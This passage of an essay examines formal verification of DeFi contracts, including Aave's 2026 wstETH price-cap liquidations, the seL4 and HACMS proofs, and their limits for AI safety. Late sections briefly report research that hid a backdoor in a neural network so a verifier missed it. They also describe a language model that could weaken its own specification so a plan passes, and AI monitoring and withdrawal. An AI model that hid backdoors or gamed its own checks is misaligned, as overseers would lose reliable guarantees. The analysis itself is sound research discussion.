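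A short calculation shows what to expect. Suppose a pool lends up to a fraction c of the collateral's value, and each reported price can be wrong by a fraction δ of the true price. In the worst case the oracle overstates the collateral and understates the asset that the borrower takes out. The true debt is then c × (1 + δ) ÷ (1 − δ) of the true collateral, so the loan is covered as long as

δ ≤ (1 − c) ÷ (1 + c)

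For a pool that lends 80%, this limit is about 11%. The tool's results agree with the formula, with limits of 17% for Compound with c at 70% and 20% for the Warp protocol with c at two thirds. For Aave, at the settings Deng and colleagues tested, the limit was 8%.

They compared these limits with the price history of ether on its most volatile days between June 2020 and September 2022. The largest price changes they found were 13.9% within about half an hour on Chainlink and 42.5% between two consecutive prices on Uniswap. They conclude that six of the seven protocols they compared had too small a margin at least some of the time. This evidence is indirect, because they measured how far the oracle's price moved, not how far it was from the market price. But just before an update, an oracle's price may well differ from the market price by about the size of the coming change.

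The proofs cover only small accounts. The solver could not handle Aave accounts with two assets within the two-minute time limit. For Compound, Deng and colleagues argue that the number of assets should make no difference, but for another protocol, Solo, going from one asset to two changed the result considerably.

They also suggest that contracts should reject prices whose error exceeds the limit, which would again require a second price feed.

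### Limits on damage

Developers can also limit losses without knowing which assumption will fail, though each kind of limit depends on assumptions of its own.

A cap has to apply to the right quantity. At Bonzo Lend, a cap on borrowing against SAUCE would have limited the loss, but a cap on deposits would not have helped because the attacker deposited so little.

MakerDAO delays new prices by an hour, which gives people time to notice a false one but also means that the price in use is out of date. When Deng and colleagues simulated a one-hour delay, it reduced one large error from 12.6% to 7.8% but raised the largest error in another period from 3.3% to 15.3%. Delays make sense if manipulation is a greater danger than a sudden genuine change in price and somebody checks the price during the hour.

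Isolated markets, like Morpho's, confine a loss only as long as they share nothing important. ChainSecurity describes Aave V4 as designed to manage liquidity across markets while keeping them isolated. These aims are in tension because a shared stock of assets can also spread losses.

An emergency pause depends on someone noticing the problem in time and having the authority to act. Kelp acted in time to stop a second theft, worth about $100 million, from its bridge. Pausing a lending protocol is riskier because it can create bad debt if liquidations stop while prices fall.

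A cap on withdrawals limits losses even before anyone notices an attack. If a pool holds $100 million and pays out at most $2 million an hour, an attack that goes unnoticed for six hours can remove at most $12 million. However, if all the honest depositors wanted to leave, withdrawing their money would take 50 hours.

### Aave's price cap, 10 March 2026

In March 2026 two such limits together caused a loss at Aave. It involved wstETH, a token that represents staked ether and gradually becomes worth more ether as it earns rewards. Aave calculates the token's price from its exchange rate with ether. Anyone who inflated this rate could borrow far more than their collateral was worth, so Aave caps it. *Correlated-asset price oracle*, the original design for the cap by BGD Labs, a firm that developed software for Aave, explains that the rate had been growing by 3 to 5% a year, and that Aave could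 ignore any much faster rise. The cap is a reference rate plus the growth permitted since a reference date. When the reported rate is higher than the cap, Aave uses the cap.

BGD Labs warned that someone would have to update the reference regularly, perhaps every month or two, to avoid pricing the token too low. According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*, the reference for wstETH had not changed for over a year. Chaos Labs managed risk for Aave and ran the program that calculated such updates. An old reference does no immediate harm if the permitted growth is generous, but the cap gradually becomes too loose to protect against manipulation. Aave DAO's *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* therefore proposed automatic updates instead of fixed limits or occasional votes. The *Risk Agents maintenance proposal*, which activated these updates, allowed the reference rate to change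 by at most 3% every three days but listed no limit for the reference date.

On 10 March 2026 the automated system made its first update. *Post-Mortem* gives the figures:

| | Exchange rate |
|---|---|
| Old reference | 1.1572 |
| Intended new reference, the rate a week earlier | 1.2282 |
| Highest new reference allowed by the 3% limit | 1.1919 |
| Resulting cap, with a week's permitted growth | 1.1939 |
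| True rate | about 1.229 |

The intended increase was 6.1%, so the contract accepted only about half of it. But the reference date moved in full, as planned, to one week before the update. The cap therefore allowed only a week's growth on a rate that was too low, and Aave priced wstETH about 2.85% below its true value.

If a borrower's collateral was all wstETH, their health factor fell by the same percentage. A position at 1.02 dropped to about 0.99 (1.02 × 0.9715), so liquidators could take its collateral. The error affected positions below about 1.029, mostly in Aave's "E-Mode", which allows larger loans when the collateral and the borrowed asset normally move together. A borrower there could reasonably have thought a 2% margin was safe, because the exchange rate between wstETH and ether normally changes very slowly.

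Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. The tokens were worth roughly $26 million, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). The liquidators underpaid by about 0.035 ether per token, or some 384 ether in total, close to the 382 that Chaos Labs reported. They also earned their usual bonuses.

Aave had no bad debt, but this is little evidence of how well its safeguards worked. The price was too low, so the collateral was worth more than the contracts assumed, and lenders were never in danger. The error was also well within the 8% limit that Deng and colleagues had calculated for an earlier version of Aave. However, a safe range has to specify whom it protects. The 8% limit concerns whether collateral covers loans, whereas borrowers need sound positions not to be liquidated. A borrower with a health factor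 of h can tolerate a downward error of only 1 − 1 ÷ h, which is about 2% when h is 1.02.

Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *Chaos Risk Agents* reports that two firms, Zellic and Hexens, had audited the contracts that passed on the updates, but it mentions no formal proof of them. The loss was a composition failure, because the program that calculated the update relied on the contract to accept it in full, although anyone could have seen from the contract's code that it would not.

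The 3% limit was supposed to contain the damage from a bad update. Without it, the new cap would have been about 1.230, just above the true rate, and the update would not have triggered any liquidations. The limit applied only to the reference, but the safety of the cap also depended on the date. Mitsch and Platzer's approach would start from the condition that the cap must stay above the current rate and derive a check on the reference and the date together.

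### Authority to change the model

The update took effect one block after the program submitted it, with no human review, according to Rekt's *Aave*. In its original design, BGD Labs had left such changes to votes and said that giving anyone else the authority would require extra checks.

Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the operator but called the incident a "narrow edge case" and denied that it showed a flaw in the core design. It said the price caps had worked for about two years without a false alarm. LlamaRisk, another firm that assesses risk for Aave, responded in the *Post-Mortem* thread that the root cause lay in Chaos Labs' program, which should have accounted for a fixed and publicly known limit. LlamaRisk said that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed the error, as would simply comparing the new cap with the current rate.

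LlamaRisk also complained more broadly that no outsider could inspect the program: "We can observe what lands onchain, but we cannot audit what generates it." It asked for the power to co-sign updates. It also asked for a public analysis of the most extreme update the limits would permit, to be done before Aave delegates any further authority. LlamaRisk was asking for a larger role for itself, but the analysis is a good idea whoever does it. It is also well suited to a prover, which could check whether every permitted update leaves the cap above the current rate. The limits permitted the March update even though it failed this test.

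Forum participants also suggested pausing liquidations automatically when the price drops abnormally. Chaos Labs replied that this could defeat the purpose of the cap. If an attacker inflated the reported rate from 1.23 to 2, the cap should limit the rate used to about 1.23. The cap would then be below the reported rate, as it was in March, so comparing the two numbers isn't enough to determine which is wrong. The cases can be distinguished by what changed, because the rate jumps in an attack, whereas the cap dropped in March. Chaos Labs plans to check each new cap against the current rate before submitting it. During an attack this check might block a correct update, but the old cap would remain in force.

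A cap that nobody can change avoids the problem of bad updates. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Capped Oracle Feed Smart Contracts* (2026) reviews a price feed made for the protocol Sky that has a permanent maximum price. This wouldn't work for the exchange rate of wstETH, which would eventually exceed any fixed maximum close enough to the current rate to be useful.

TokenLogic (2026), in *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, asked Aave's voters to set aside 513.19 ether to reimburse the affected borrowers. After Aave recovered part of the liquidators' gains, the expected net cost to its treasury was 316.94 ether. One participant supported the refund but wanted the firm responsible to repay the treasury, arguing that the firms Aave employs have no financial reason to be careful if the treasury pays for every mistake. Miller (2026), in *Chaos Labs Ends Partnership with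 Aave Amidst Risk Management Disagreements*, reports that Chaos Labs announced in April that it was leaving Aave because of disagreements over risk management and finances.

### When detection comes too late

LlamaRisk noticed the unusual liquidations within minutes, but liquidators already had the collateral by then. Chaos Labs reduced the limit on borrowing wstETH to a single token. ACI's *Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* describes this as a temporary measure to minimise exposure, but it could not reverse liquidations that had already happened.

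*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) explains why physical systems need early warnings. In pure software, it may be enough to monitor the safety property itself and stop the program when the property fails, but for a car "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else". Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can always replace a bad decision before it takes effect. If the physical world departs from the model, however, their proof of recovery requires the fallback to act from the moment the departure begins, and a monitor detects the departure only through its effects.

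Unlike a car, a smart contract can undo everything that has happened in a transaction until the transaction ends. It can therefore check the safety property itself at the end and cancel the transaction if the property has failed. Euler's solvency check works this way.

A contract cannot cancel a transaction after it is complete. A flash-loan attack can begin and end within a single transaction, so an outside monitor that examines completed transactions may raise the alarm only after the money has gone. Only a check inside the contract is certain to run in time, and it can use only data the contract can read. Such a check could have cancelled Balancer's underpriced swaps, because the loss was visible in the pool's own balances.

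Developers can make some irreversible actions temporarily reversible by adding a delay between the request and its execution. If Kelp's bridge had held large releases for a day, somebody could have compared the message counts on the two blockchains and cancelled the false release. This works only if somebody makes the comparison, and honest users would also have to wait a day. Drift had removed such a waiting period a few days before its loss. Liquidations are harder to delay because lenders rely on them happening quickly when prices really fall.

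### Models that correct themselves

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for AI systems that find and correct errors in their own world models. Its example is a warehouse robot that has learned its model mostly from trips along the main corridor. The model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that a verifier should track how reliable the model is in each area and mark the shortcut as uncertified. This would warn the robot before it acted, unlike a monitor that waits for an observation to contradict the model.

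The agenda makes proposals and reports no new experiments. Delgrange cites existing methods for learning world models with a measurable error, but current estimates of that error are conservative and often assume that the data keeps coming from the same situations or that the system has already explored everything. Researchers have also extended to deep learning some theorems about safe improvement, in which a system changes its behaviour only if the change is no worse under every model that fits the data. Delgrange notes that this work does not yet include practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

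In the most ambitious proposal, a language model would respond to an entirely new situation by writing a new world model as a program. A verifier would check the program against the specification, and the language model would correct whatever the verifier rejected. The verifier can show that the program is consistent with the specification, but only further observation can show that the program describes the warehouse. Aave's automated system had a similar but much smaller task, updating an outdated assumption about the world, and its first correction introduced a new error.

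In Delgrange's example, the language model can also revise the specification. When a blocked corridor makes part of the robot's original task impossible, the language model rewrites that part and the verifier checks the new plan against the revised specification. A plan can then pass only because the specification has become weaker, so somebody would have to decide beforehand which parts the language model may never change, such as the rule against hitting workers.

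## What verified software has delivered, and how its guarantees are worded

Most of the evidence so far has come from losses. This understates the benefits of formal verification, because when a proof prevents a failure there is no incident to investigate. The successes are easier to see in older projects outside finance, where developers have kept records for years and some have paid experts to attack the software.

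### The seL4 record

seL4, the operating-system kernel whose developers publish what they take on trust, has one of the longest records. Its main proof shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what the specification describes and nothing else. Further proofs show that, without permission, one application can't change another's data, interfere with its use of the machine or learn its secrets. seL4's developers report no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they finished the main proof in 2009, after more than 15 years of testing and use.

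They also report defects in kernel configurations that have no proof, such as the multicore one. Even in verified configurations, people have found small defects in everything the proof assumes is correct, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This comparison is fairly good evidence that the proof accounts for the difference in defects, since the same project produced both the verified and the unverified code, although the unverified parts may also be harder to get right.

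Testing of CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its output does what the C source code prescribes, also found bugs only in what the proof took on trust. In 2011 John Regehr and colleagues tested compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) explain in *The HACMS program* that CompCert's bugs were in a part without a proof and in the model of the hardware. Six years of computing time turned up no bugs in its proved middle stages, where every other compiler tested had some.

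These results took years of work. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took two person-years to design and write, eleven to prove correct and nine more for research on the proof tools, while CompCert took three in all. They suggest that the specifications explain part of the difference, because one can define a correct compiler in a sentence but not a correct kernel.

### Attacking a helicopter

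From 2012 DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded a more adversarial test. In its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), researchers rebuilt the software of a hobby quadcopter and much of the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A "Red Team" of professional hackers with access to the source code and design documents then attacked both aircraft.

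Before the rebuild, the Red Team had taken over the quadcopter in flight. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke into the helicopter within an hour. After the first phase of the rebuild, the Red Team spent six weeks trying to attack the quadcopter by radio and failed. The researchers had proved, among other things, that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or unauthenticated.

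In the second phase, the computer that handled communications now ran seL4, which divided it into two partitions, one for critical software and one for an ordinary Linux system with a camera application. The Red Team started with full control of the Linux partition. In six weeks it could wreck the camera application, but it could not get out of the partition or disrupt the flight.

These results don't show how much the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter sent its commands unencrypted, and the researchers added authentication, a safer programming language and a new architecture at the same time. Careful engineers could have done much of this without formal proofs. The partition test is more specific evidence, because seL4's proofs are about confining a hostile program.

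Confinement also suits proof unusually well because it concerns what happens inside the computer. The property P and the requirement R are then nearly the same, whereas a lending pool's requirement depends on prices that its code can't check. HACMS's guarantees also stopped where it depended on people. Cofer and colleagues assumed that every command from an authorised user is legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. They write that if an attacker takes over such a user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". Drift had much the same problem when members of its Security Council signed approvals they apparently didn't understand.

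### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems store copies of the same data on several computers and must keep them consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, none of them in how the systems implemented their core protocols.

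| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified code and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client repeated the condition it came after, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported any program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood |

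For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports for four deployed systems without proofs and found 12 bugs in the corresponding protocols, at least one in each system. They caution against comparing bug totals, because the deployed systems have far more features and users.

The shim layer counts as part of the trusted base. By the test used here for DeFi losses, most of the 11 shim bugs were composition failures, because anyone reading the shim's code could have seen that it didn't do what the verified code relied on. In one bug of a different kind, a function generated from Verdi's verified code ran out of memory and crashed the server when another computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof remained valid because it assumed unlimited memory.

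The other specification bug concerned duplicate requests. If a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter and the network delivers the request twice, the counter should go up by only 1. IronFleet's server handled this correctly, but the specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, but added a comment to the code to clarify this.

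Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component misbehaves only if the programmer makes a mistake and a flaw in the specification or the tool lets it through. If one program in 10 has a serious mistake and the specification misses one such mistake in 20, one program in 200 will have a serious mistake that gets through. This assumes that the programmer's mistakes and the specification's flaws are unrelated. At Balancer they were probably related, because anyone who believed the rounding error was negligible had no reason to write a rule about it.

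A proof about a design protects the running code even less. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, and many programmers have written their own versions of it. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, tested such programs for bugs and concluded that the code is only as solid as its programmers' assumptions. The proof was about the design, and nobody had proved that the code followed it, so neither a proved part nor its trusted base failed in these cases.

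### Proofs for 123 libraries

AI has since made proofs about code much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs start from fuzz tests, small programs that feed data into a library to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 of these tests. In the notation used for Aave's rules, the property is roughly

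{any input under 64 MB} run the test program {it exits normally}

where a normal exit excludes crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

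The property covers only what the test program does with the library, and another program may use the library differently. It holds in a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, but most phones and servers have other kinds of processor and so run different compiled code. Proving things about compiled code avoids having to trust the compiler, but only for that compiled version. If a compiler for another processor had a fault like Vyper's, these proofs would not reveal it.

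A program can also exit normally with the wrong answer. An XML reader that returned an empty document for every file would satisfy the property. In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Fleischer, Matrosov and colleagues explain that logic bugs, which break the implicit rules of how a program should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Balancer's contracts didn't crash either. OpenNET reports a stronger result from the same project, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its data format.

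Other teams are extending such proofs to more widely used processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while running one compiled program on an x86 processor, the kind in most desktop computers and servers. The model of the processor is then part of the trusted base. Leip notes that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V, and CompCert's bugs show that a hardware model can be wrong.

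OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof for the 123 libraries. Nobody needs to read them because a proof checker can verify them, but people still have to read the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes this point about another recent success. An Anthropic engineer used a few short prompts to have Claude describe a program formally, mostly in the proof language Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, call this an excellent way to find bugs but write that it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and assumptions.

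### How the same result gets stronger in the telling

Readers usually learn about a proof from a summary, and summaries of the HACMS proofs vary widely in what they claim. Cofer and colleagues call their software "provably secure against many classes of cyber-attack". At a 2017 briefing, Cofer said the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker" (Aviation Today, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, 2017). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* called the quadcopter's software "unhackable". The Red Team, which had tried to hack it, credited the programme with "revolutionary advances" and rated the vehicles above most systems already in use, but described them as resilient against "most forms of attack".

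Certora's descriptions of its own reports differ in the same way. For Aave's Vault contract, Certora states that its prover proved the code "correct with respect to the formal rules written by the Certora team". For Aave's Risk-Steward contracts, which control changes to the protocol's risk settings, it states that its analysis "confirms the correctness and safety of the contracts". Only the first description gives readers a reason to look up the rules, although a prover always establishes correctness with respect to some rule. Certora's rule-by-rule report on Aave V2 was more precise than either description.

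seL4's developers are the most careful of all. In the forum discussion *Which code is verified?*, one of them explains that every piece of C code in the file they verify has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it or never runs as part of the kernel. They even publish an assumption that they know to be false. Their proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can travel, and seL4's list of assumptions points out that the model leaves out timing. An application might therefore learn something about another from how long an operation takes. The theorem is still valid for the channels in the model, and readers know which ones are missing.

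### An honest claim

The failures in earlier sections suggest what a claim about verified code should contain:

- The exact version of the code. Without it, nobody can tell whether a proof covered the code that failed at Compound.
- The property, in plain words that promise no more than the formal rule. "Accounts stay healthy under all conditions" promised more than Euler's proof could deliver.
- The assumptions, and who is responsible for each. On Morpho, it was easy to overlook that somebody had to answer for a fixed price.
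- The trusted base. The locks in Curve's pools depended on a compiler that few depositors can have thought about.
- Whatever the verifiers simplified, such as Balancer's arithmetic.
- Events that would void the claim. When Kelp's bridge went from two verifiers to one, any assurance based on the old setting lapsed without notice.

A claim by DARPA shows how much such a list can change. In DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, DARPA writes that the hackers in the helicopter's camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition". The case study mentions neither seL4 nor its assumptions. With the conditions from seL4's developers and the HACMS researchers, the claim would look something like this:

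| Part of the claim | DARPA's claim, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Version | seL4, version [to be filled in], with settings [to be filled in], on processor [to be filled in] |
| Property | Software in the camera partition cannot change the critical software's data or interfere with its use of the computer, except through channels that the system's configuration allows |
| Assumptions | The configuration is right. No device under the partition's control can overwrite the memory of the kernel or the critical software. Attackers have no physical access |
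| Trusted base | The processor, the kernel's assembly and start-up code, the proof tools, most of the tool that assembled the system, and the compiler unless the proofs extend to the compiled kernel |
| Simplified | The model leaves out timing, so the partition might still learn secrets |
| Void if | Anyone changes the kernel, its settings or the processor, or adds a device that can write to memory without the kernel's control |

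The blanks in the first row matter because, according to Cofer and colleagues, the helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor and the researchers used seL4 to run Linux as a guest. seL4's developers cite the x86 extensions for running guest systems as an example of a configuration that has no proof and has had defects. If the rebuilt helicopter relied on those extensions, the proofs did not cover its kernel. The Red Team's failure to escape the partition would still be good evidence that it was secure, but that evidence would come from a test rather than a proof.

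The assumption about devices also matters because some devices write to memory directly, without going through the processor, so the kernel can't check what they write. seL4's developers warn that the proof applies to a system with such devices only if the software controlling them is verified or has a verified component around it. On the quadcopter, the Linux partition had access to low-level drivers for the camera and WiFi hardware, so an engineer would want to check early whether this condition was met.

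### Who would read it?

Most people may ignore such a table. Anyone could read the fixed prices in Morpho's oracles, but people still relied on them. Even experts who read the table may miss something. Fonseca and colleagues were looking for flaws, and they admit that it wasn't obvious to them at first that IronFleet's specification allowed duplicate requests.

The objection holds for depositors, but a few specialists, such as Aave's risk managers and Morpho's curators, often decide on behalf of many of them. A table with the entry "void if the bridge relies on fewer than two verifiers" would have given Aave's risk managers a specific condition to check, and made it harder for them to explain afterwards why they hadn't checked it.

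A program can check some conditions without relying on a reader. A lending pool can refuse an old price, and a monitor can raise an alarm when a bridge changes its number of verifiers. Tests can also check a specification. seL4's developers test even verified code to confirm that the specification describes what they intended, and Fonseca and colleagues found that random changes to IronFleet's code could reveal the missing rule. The list should therefore separate conditions that a program checks from those that a person must check.

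### Evidence for the assumptions

Even a complete list of assumptions gives no reason to believe them. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power deal with this by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, which are statements that are either true or false; evidence, such as test results or formal proofs; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims.

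For the lending pool, the main claim might be that the collateral will cover the loans. It depends on four smaller ones:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| No new loan exceeds 80% of the collateral's reported value | A formal proof |
| The true price is never more than 20% below the reported one | Comparison with a second price feed, and a limit on what an attacker could gain by moving the price |
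| Liquidators act before the collateral is worth less than the debt | Records from past crashes, including days when the network was congested |
| The market can absorb all the collateral that may need selling | Regular measurements of trading depth, and a cap on deposits |

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 20%, whether or not the claims are related. Proving the first claim lowers that limit to 15%, and more work on the proof can't reduce it. To lower it further, developers have to work on the claims about the market. A real safety case would have to justify its probabilities for those claims, given that someone could profit from making the claims false.

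HACMS researchers generated parts of such an argument automatically. One of their claims was that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from its ground station. This claim holds only if the encryption is sound and every command passes through decryption before anything acts on it. A tool called Resolute checked the second condition by tracing messages through a model of the system's architecture, and it updated the argument whenever engineers changed the model. A similar tool for rsETH could have flagged the change from two verifiers to one if somebody had connected it to the bridge's settings.

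A safety case can also end up justifying a decision already made, because the people who write it usually want approval. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each case for completeness, and that a trusted registry keep the verified versions and share them with oversight organisations. They also warn that the traditional method assumes a fixed design with well-understood behaviour, whereas developers often discover what an AI system can do only after training it. Companies that build on another firm's AI model may not control when it changes, so the evidence in their safety case can become outdated even if they change nothing.

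## How far the DeFi record applies to AI

A sceptic could turn the losses in DeFi into an argument against guaranteed safe AI:

1. DeFi programs are small, digital and exactly specified, which makes them unusually good subjects for proof.
2. Verified programs still failed, through properties that nobody had proved and assumptions outside the proof.
3. AI systems act in a world that is harder to model than a blockchain.
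4. Proofs about AI will therefore leave larger gaps.

The conclusion probably holds for some uses of AI but not others. The first premise is wrong about what was easy in DeFi, and the third isn't true of every AI system.

### Easy programs, hard requirements

DeFi programs are small and digital. All of a blockchain's computers run the same bytecode and must get the same result, so a prover can work on exactly the program that runs. This helps with the first step of the argument for trusting a system, which is to prove that the code C satisfies the property P.

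But most of these programs have no exact specification. The bytecode determines what a contract will do, whereas a specification describes what people want it to do. Aave had no formal solvency rule in 2020, and Balancer's two proved properties put no limit on what a pool could give away in a swap.

The second step, from P to the requirement R, is harder for a lending pool than for some physical machines. Whether the pool's loans are covered depends on what the collateral would sell for, and some traders profit when the pool's assumption about that price is false. DARPA's helicopter had more complicated software than a lending pool and flew through real weather, but one of its requirements, that a hostile program stay inside its partition, concerned only events in the computer. The professional attackers failed to violate that requirement.

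In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels, which are properties, specification, implementation and reality, and sees the gap between each level and the next as a substantial difficulty. In DeFi, the gap between specification and implementation is narrow, but the gap between implementation and reality is wide. The problems that undermined proofs in DeFi may therefore not undermine them everywhere else. An AI system that has to meet a more modest requirement than a lending pool could leave a smaller gap.

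The second premise is true but too weak to support the sceptic's conclusion. In the six incidents involving verified code, no proved property is known to have failed, so the trouble came from outside the proofs. But the six cases were hand-picked, so they show only that such failures happen, not how often.

### When the program is a neural network

Neural networks make even the first step harder than the argument implies, because a network's behaviour comes from a long list of numbers set by training, and an engineer can't read a rule off any of them. Verifiers can still prove some properties of smaller networks, for instance that sufficiently small changes to a picture won't alter the label the network gives it.

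Some of these proofs have failed because of rounding, which also caused the loss at Balancer. A verifier may treat a network's arithmetic as exact, whereas the computer running the network rounds. In the common 32-bit number format, the calculation

(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

gives 0 for every x between 0 and 1, because the format has no room for the small number next to the large one. In exact arithmetic it gives x. If a network used the result to decide whether to brake, a proof in exact arithmetic could cover a network that brakes while the car runs one that doesn't.

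Around 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used such rounding errors to find inputs that changed a network's answer even though a verifier had certified it as stable. Dániel Zombori, Márk Jelasity and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network with numbers of very different sizes, so that rounding errors made the verifier miss it. Both groups produced these failures on purpose, so they don't show how often such failures would occur by accident.

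In the terms used for DeFi, this is a failure of the trusted base, since the network that ran differed slightly from the one in the proof. Engineers can repair it by proving a margin larger than the rounding error. If rounding can change the gap between the two highest scores by at most 0.001, and the verifier proves that the right answer always leads by at least 0.01, the right answer still scores highest on the real machine. The rounding limit has to hold for that particular machine, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. Establishing the limit takes extra work, but the necessary information is available, unlike the true price of a lending pool's collateral.

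### A controller and an adviser

Whether the world is harder to model for an AI system than for DeFi depends on what the system is for. A learned controller for the water tank described by Mitsch and Platzer needs a model of one quantity, the water level, which a gauge measures. Engineers can test how far the real flow differs from the model, and no attacker is steering the flow towards cases the model gets wrong. A monitor checks each decision, so nobody has to verify the learned controller itself.

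Aviation has more realistic examples. Cofer (2023), in slides on work by the aerospace company Collins, asks whether small disturbances in a network's inputs can cause large changes in its output, and how the network responds near the edge of the conditions it was designed for. Under a contract with the European aviation regulator, Collins tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment.

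Suppose a 1% change in a sensor reading may change a network's estimate of how long a part will last by at most 5%, so an estimate of 500 hours must stay between 475 and 525. This rule needs no world model, but a network that answered "500 hours" for every part would satisfy it. To conclude that parts won't fail early, engineers also need a model of wear. They can build one by running parts until they break, and studying that model doesn't make a bearing wear out faster.

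Now take a chatbot that advises people on medicines. One could try to prove

P: no reply recommends more than the maximum daily dose on the label.

The requirement R is that people who follow the advice come to no harm. P ensures R only if the user takes no other medicine with the same ingredient, has no illness that lowers the safe dose, and understands the reply. The chatbot can ask about these conditions, but it receives only what the user reports, just as the pool receives p and not q. If the model allows for every possible illness, the chatbot can recommend hardly anything, much as a pool that allows for every possible price can't lend.

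Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an outside, ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. Young proposes enforcing limits physically instead, so that they hold whatever the software does. For example, a valve could be made too narrow to overfill the tank between two readings, though it is hard to think of an equivalent limit for advice.

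The abstract of *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote at the programming-language conference PLDI, promises methods that certify safety properties, including the risk of catastrophic conversations, with guarantees that generalise better than benchmarks or red teaming. That would improve on testing, but a certificate has to define which conversations it covers, and a user who hunts for exceptions can go outside them. The (1 − e)ⁿ bound has the same problem when somebody profits from the model's errors. A conversation that looks harmless can also lead a particular user to take the wrong medicine.

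The division between narrow and open-ended uses also appears among AI agents, systems in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents. When developers lay out an agent's possible steps in advance, a program can check the whole plan. One such tool checked workflows of up to 5,000 steps in under a second, and its developers used it to find that 55% of the 18 workflows they examined broke a rule about human approval. But most agents in use plan as they go, and the verified systems in the survey handle plans of only about 5 to 30 actions.

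An open-ended system can still have narrow requirements. An assistant that manages somebody's money may give advice that nobody can verify, but a proof can show that it can't transfer more than $500 without the owner's approval. The owner still has to understand what they are approving, and a lack of understanding is apparently what went wrong at Drift. The sceptic's fourth step is therefore convincing for the chatbot's advice, weaker for the assistant's transfers and wrong for the water tank.

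### Restricting, monitoring and withdrawing

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI can reply that DeFi is an unusually harsh place to run a program. Anyone can attack a contract anonymously and collect the money at once, and its developers may have no way to change the code. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can choose who uses it and for what, monitor it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

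This reply is strong because many world-model errors would do little damage if somebody could stop the system between the first sign of trouble and the loss. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, announced a proof extending Gödel's logic to AI, which it says supports continuous monitoring and updating as a security model. Most AI companies can take that approach, but a lending pool with a permanent oracle can't. The companies lose this advantage once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, because anyone can then keep running a copy.

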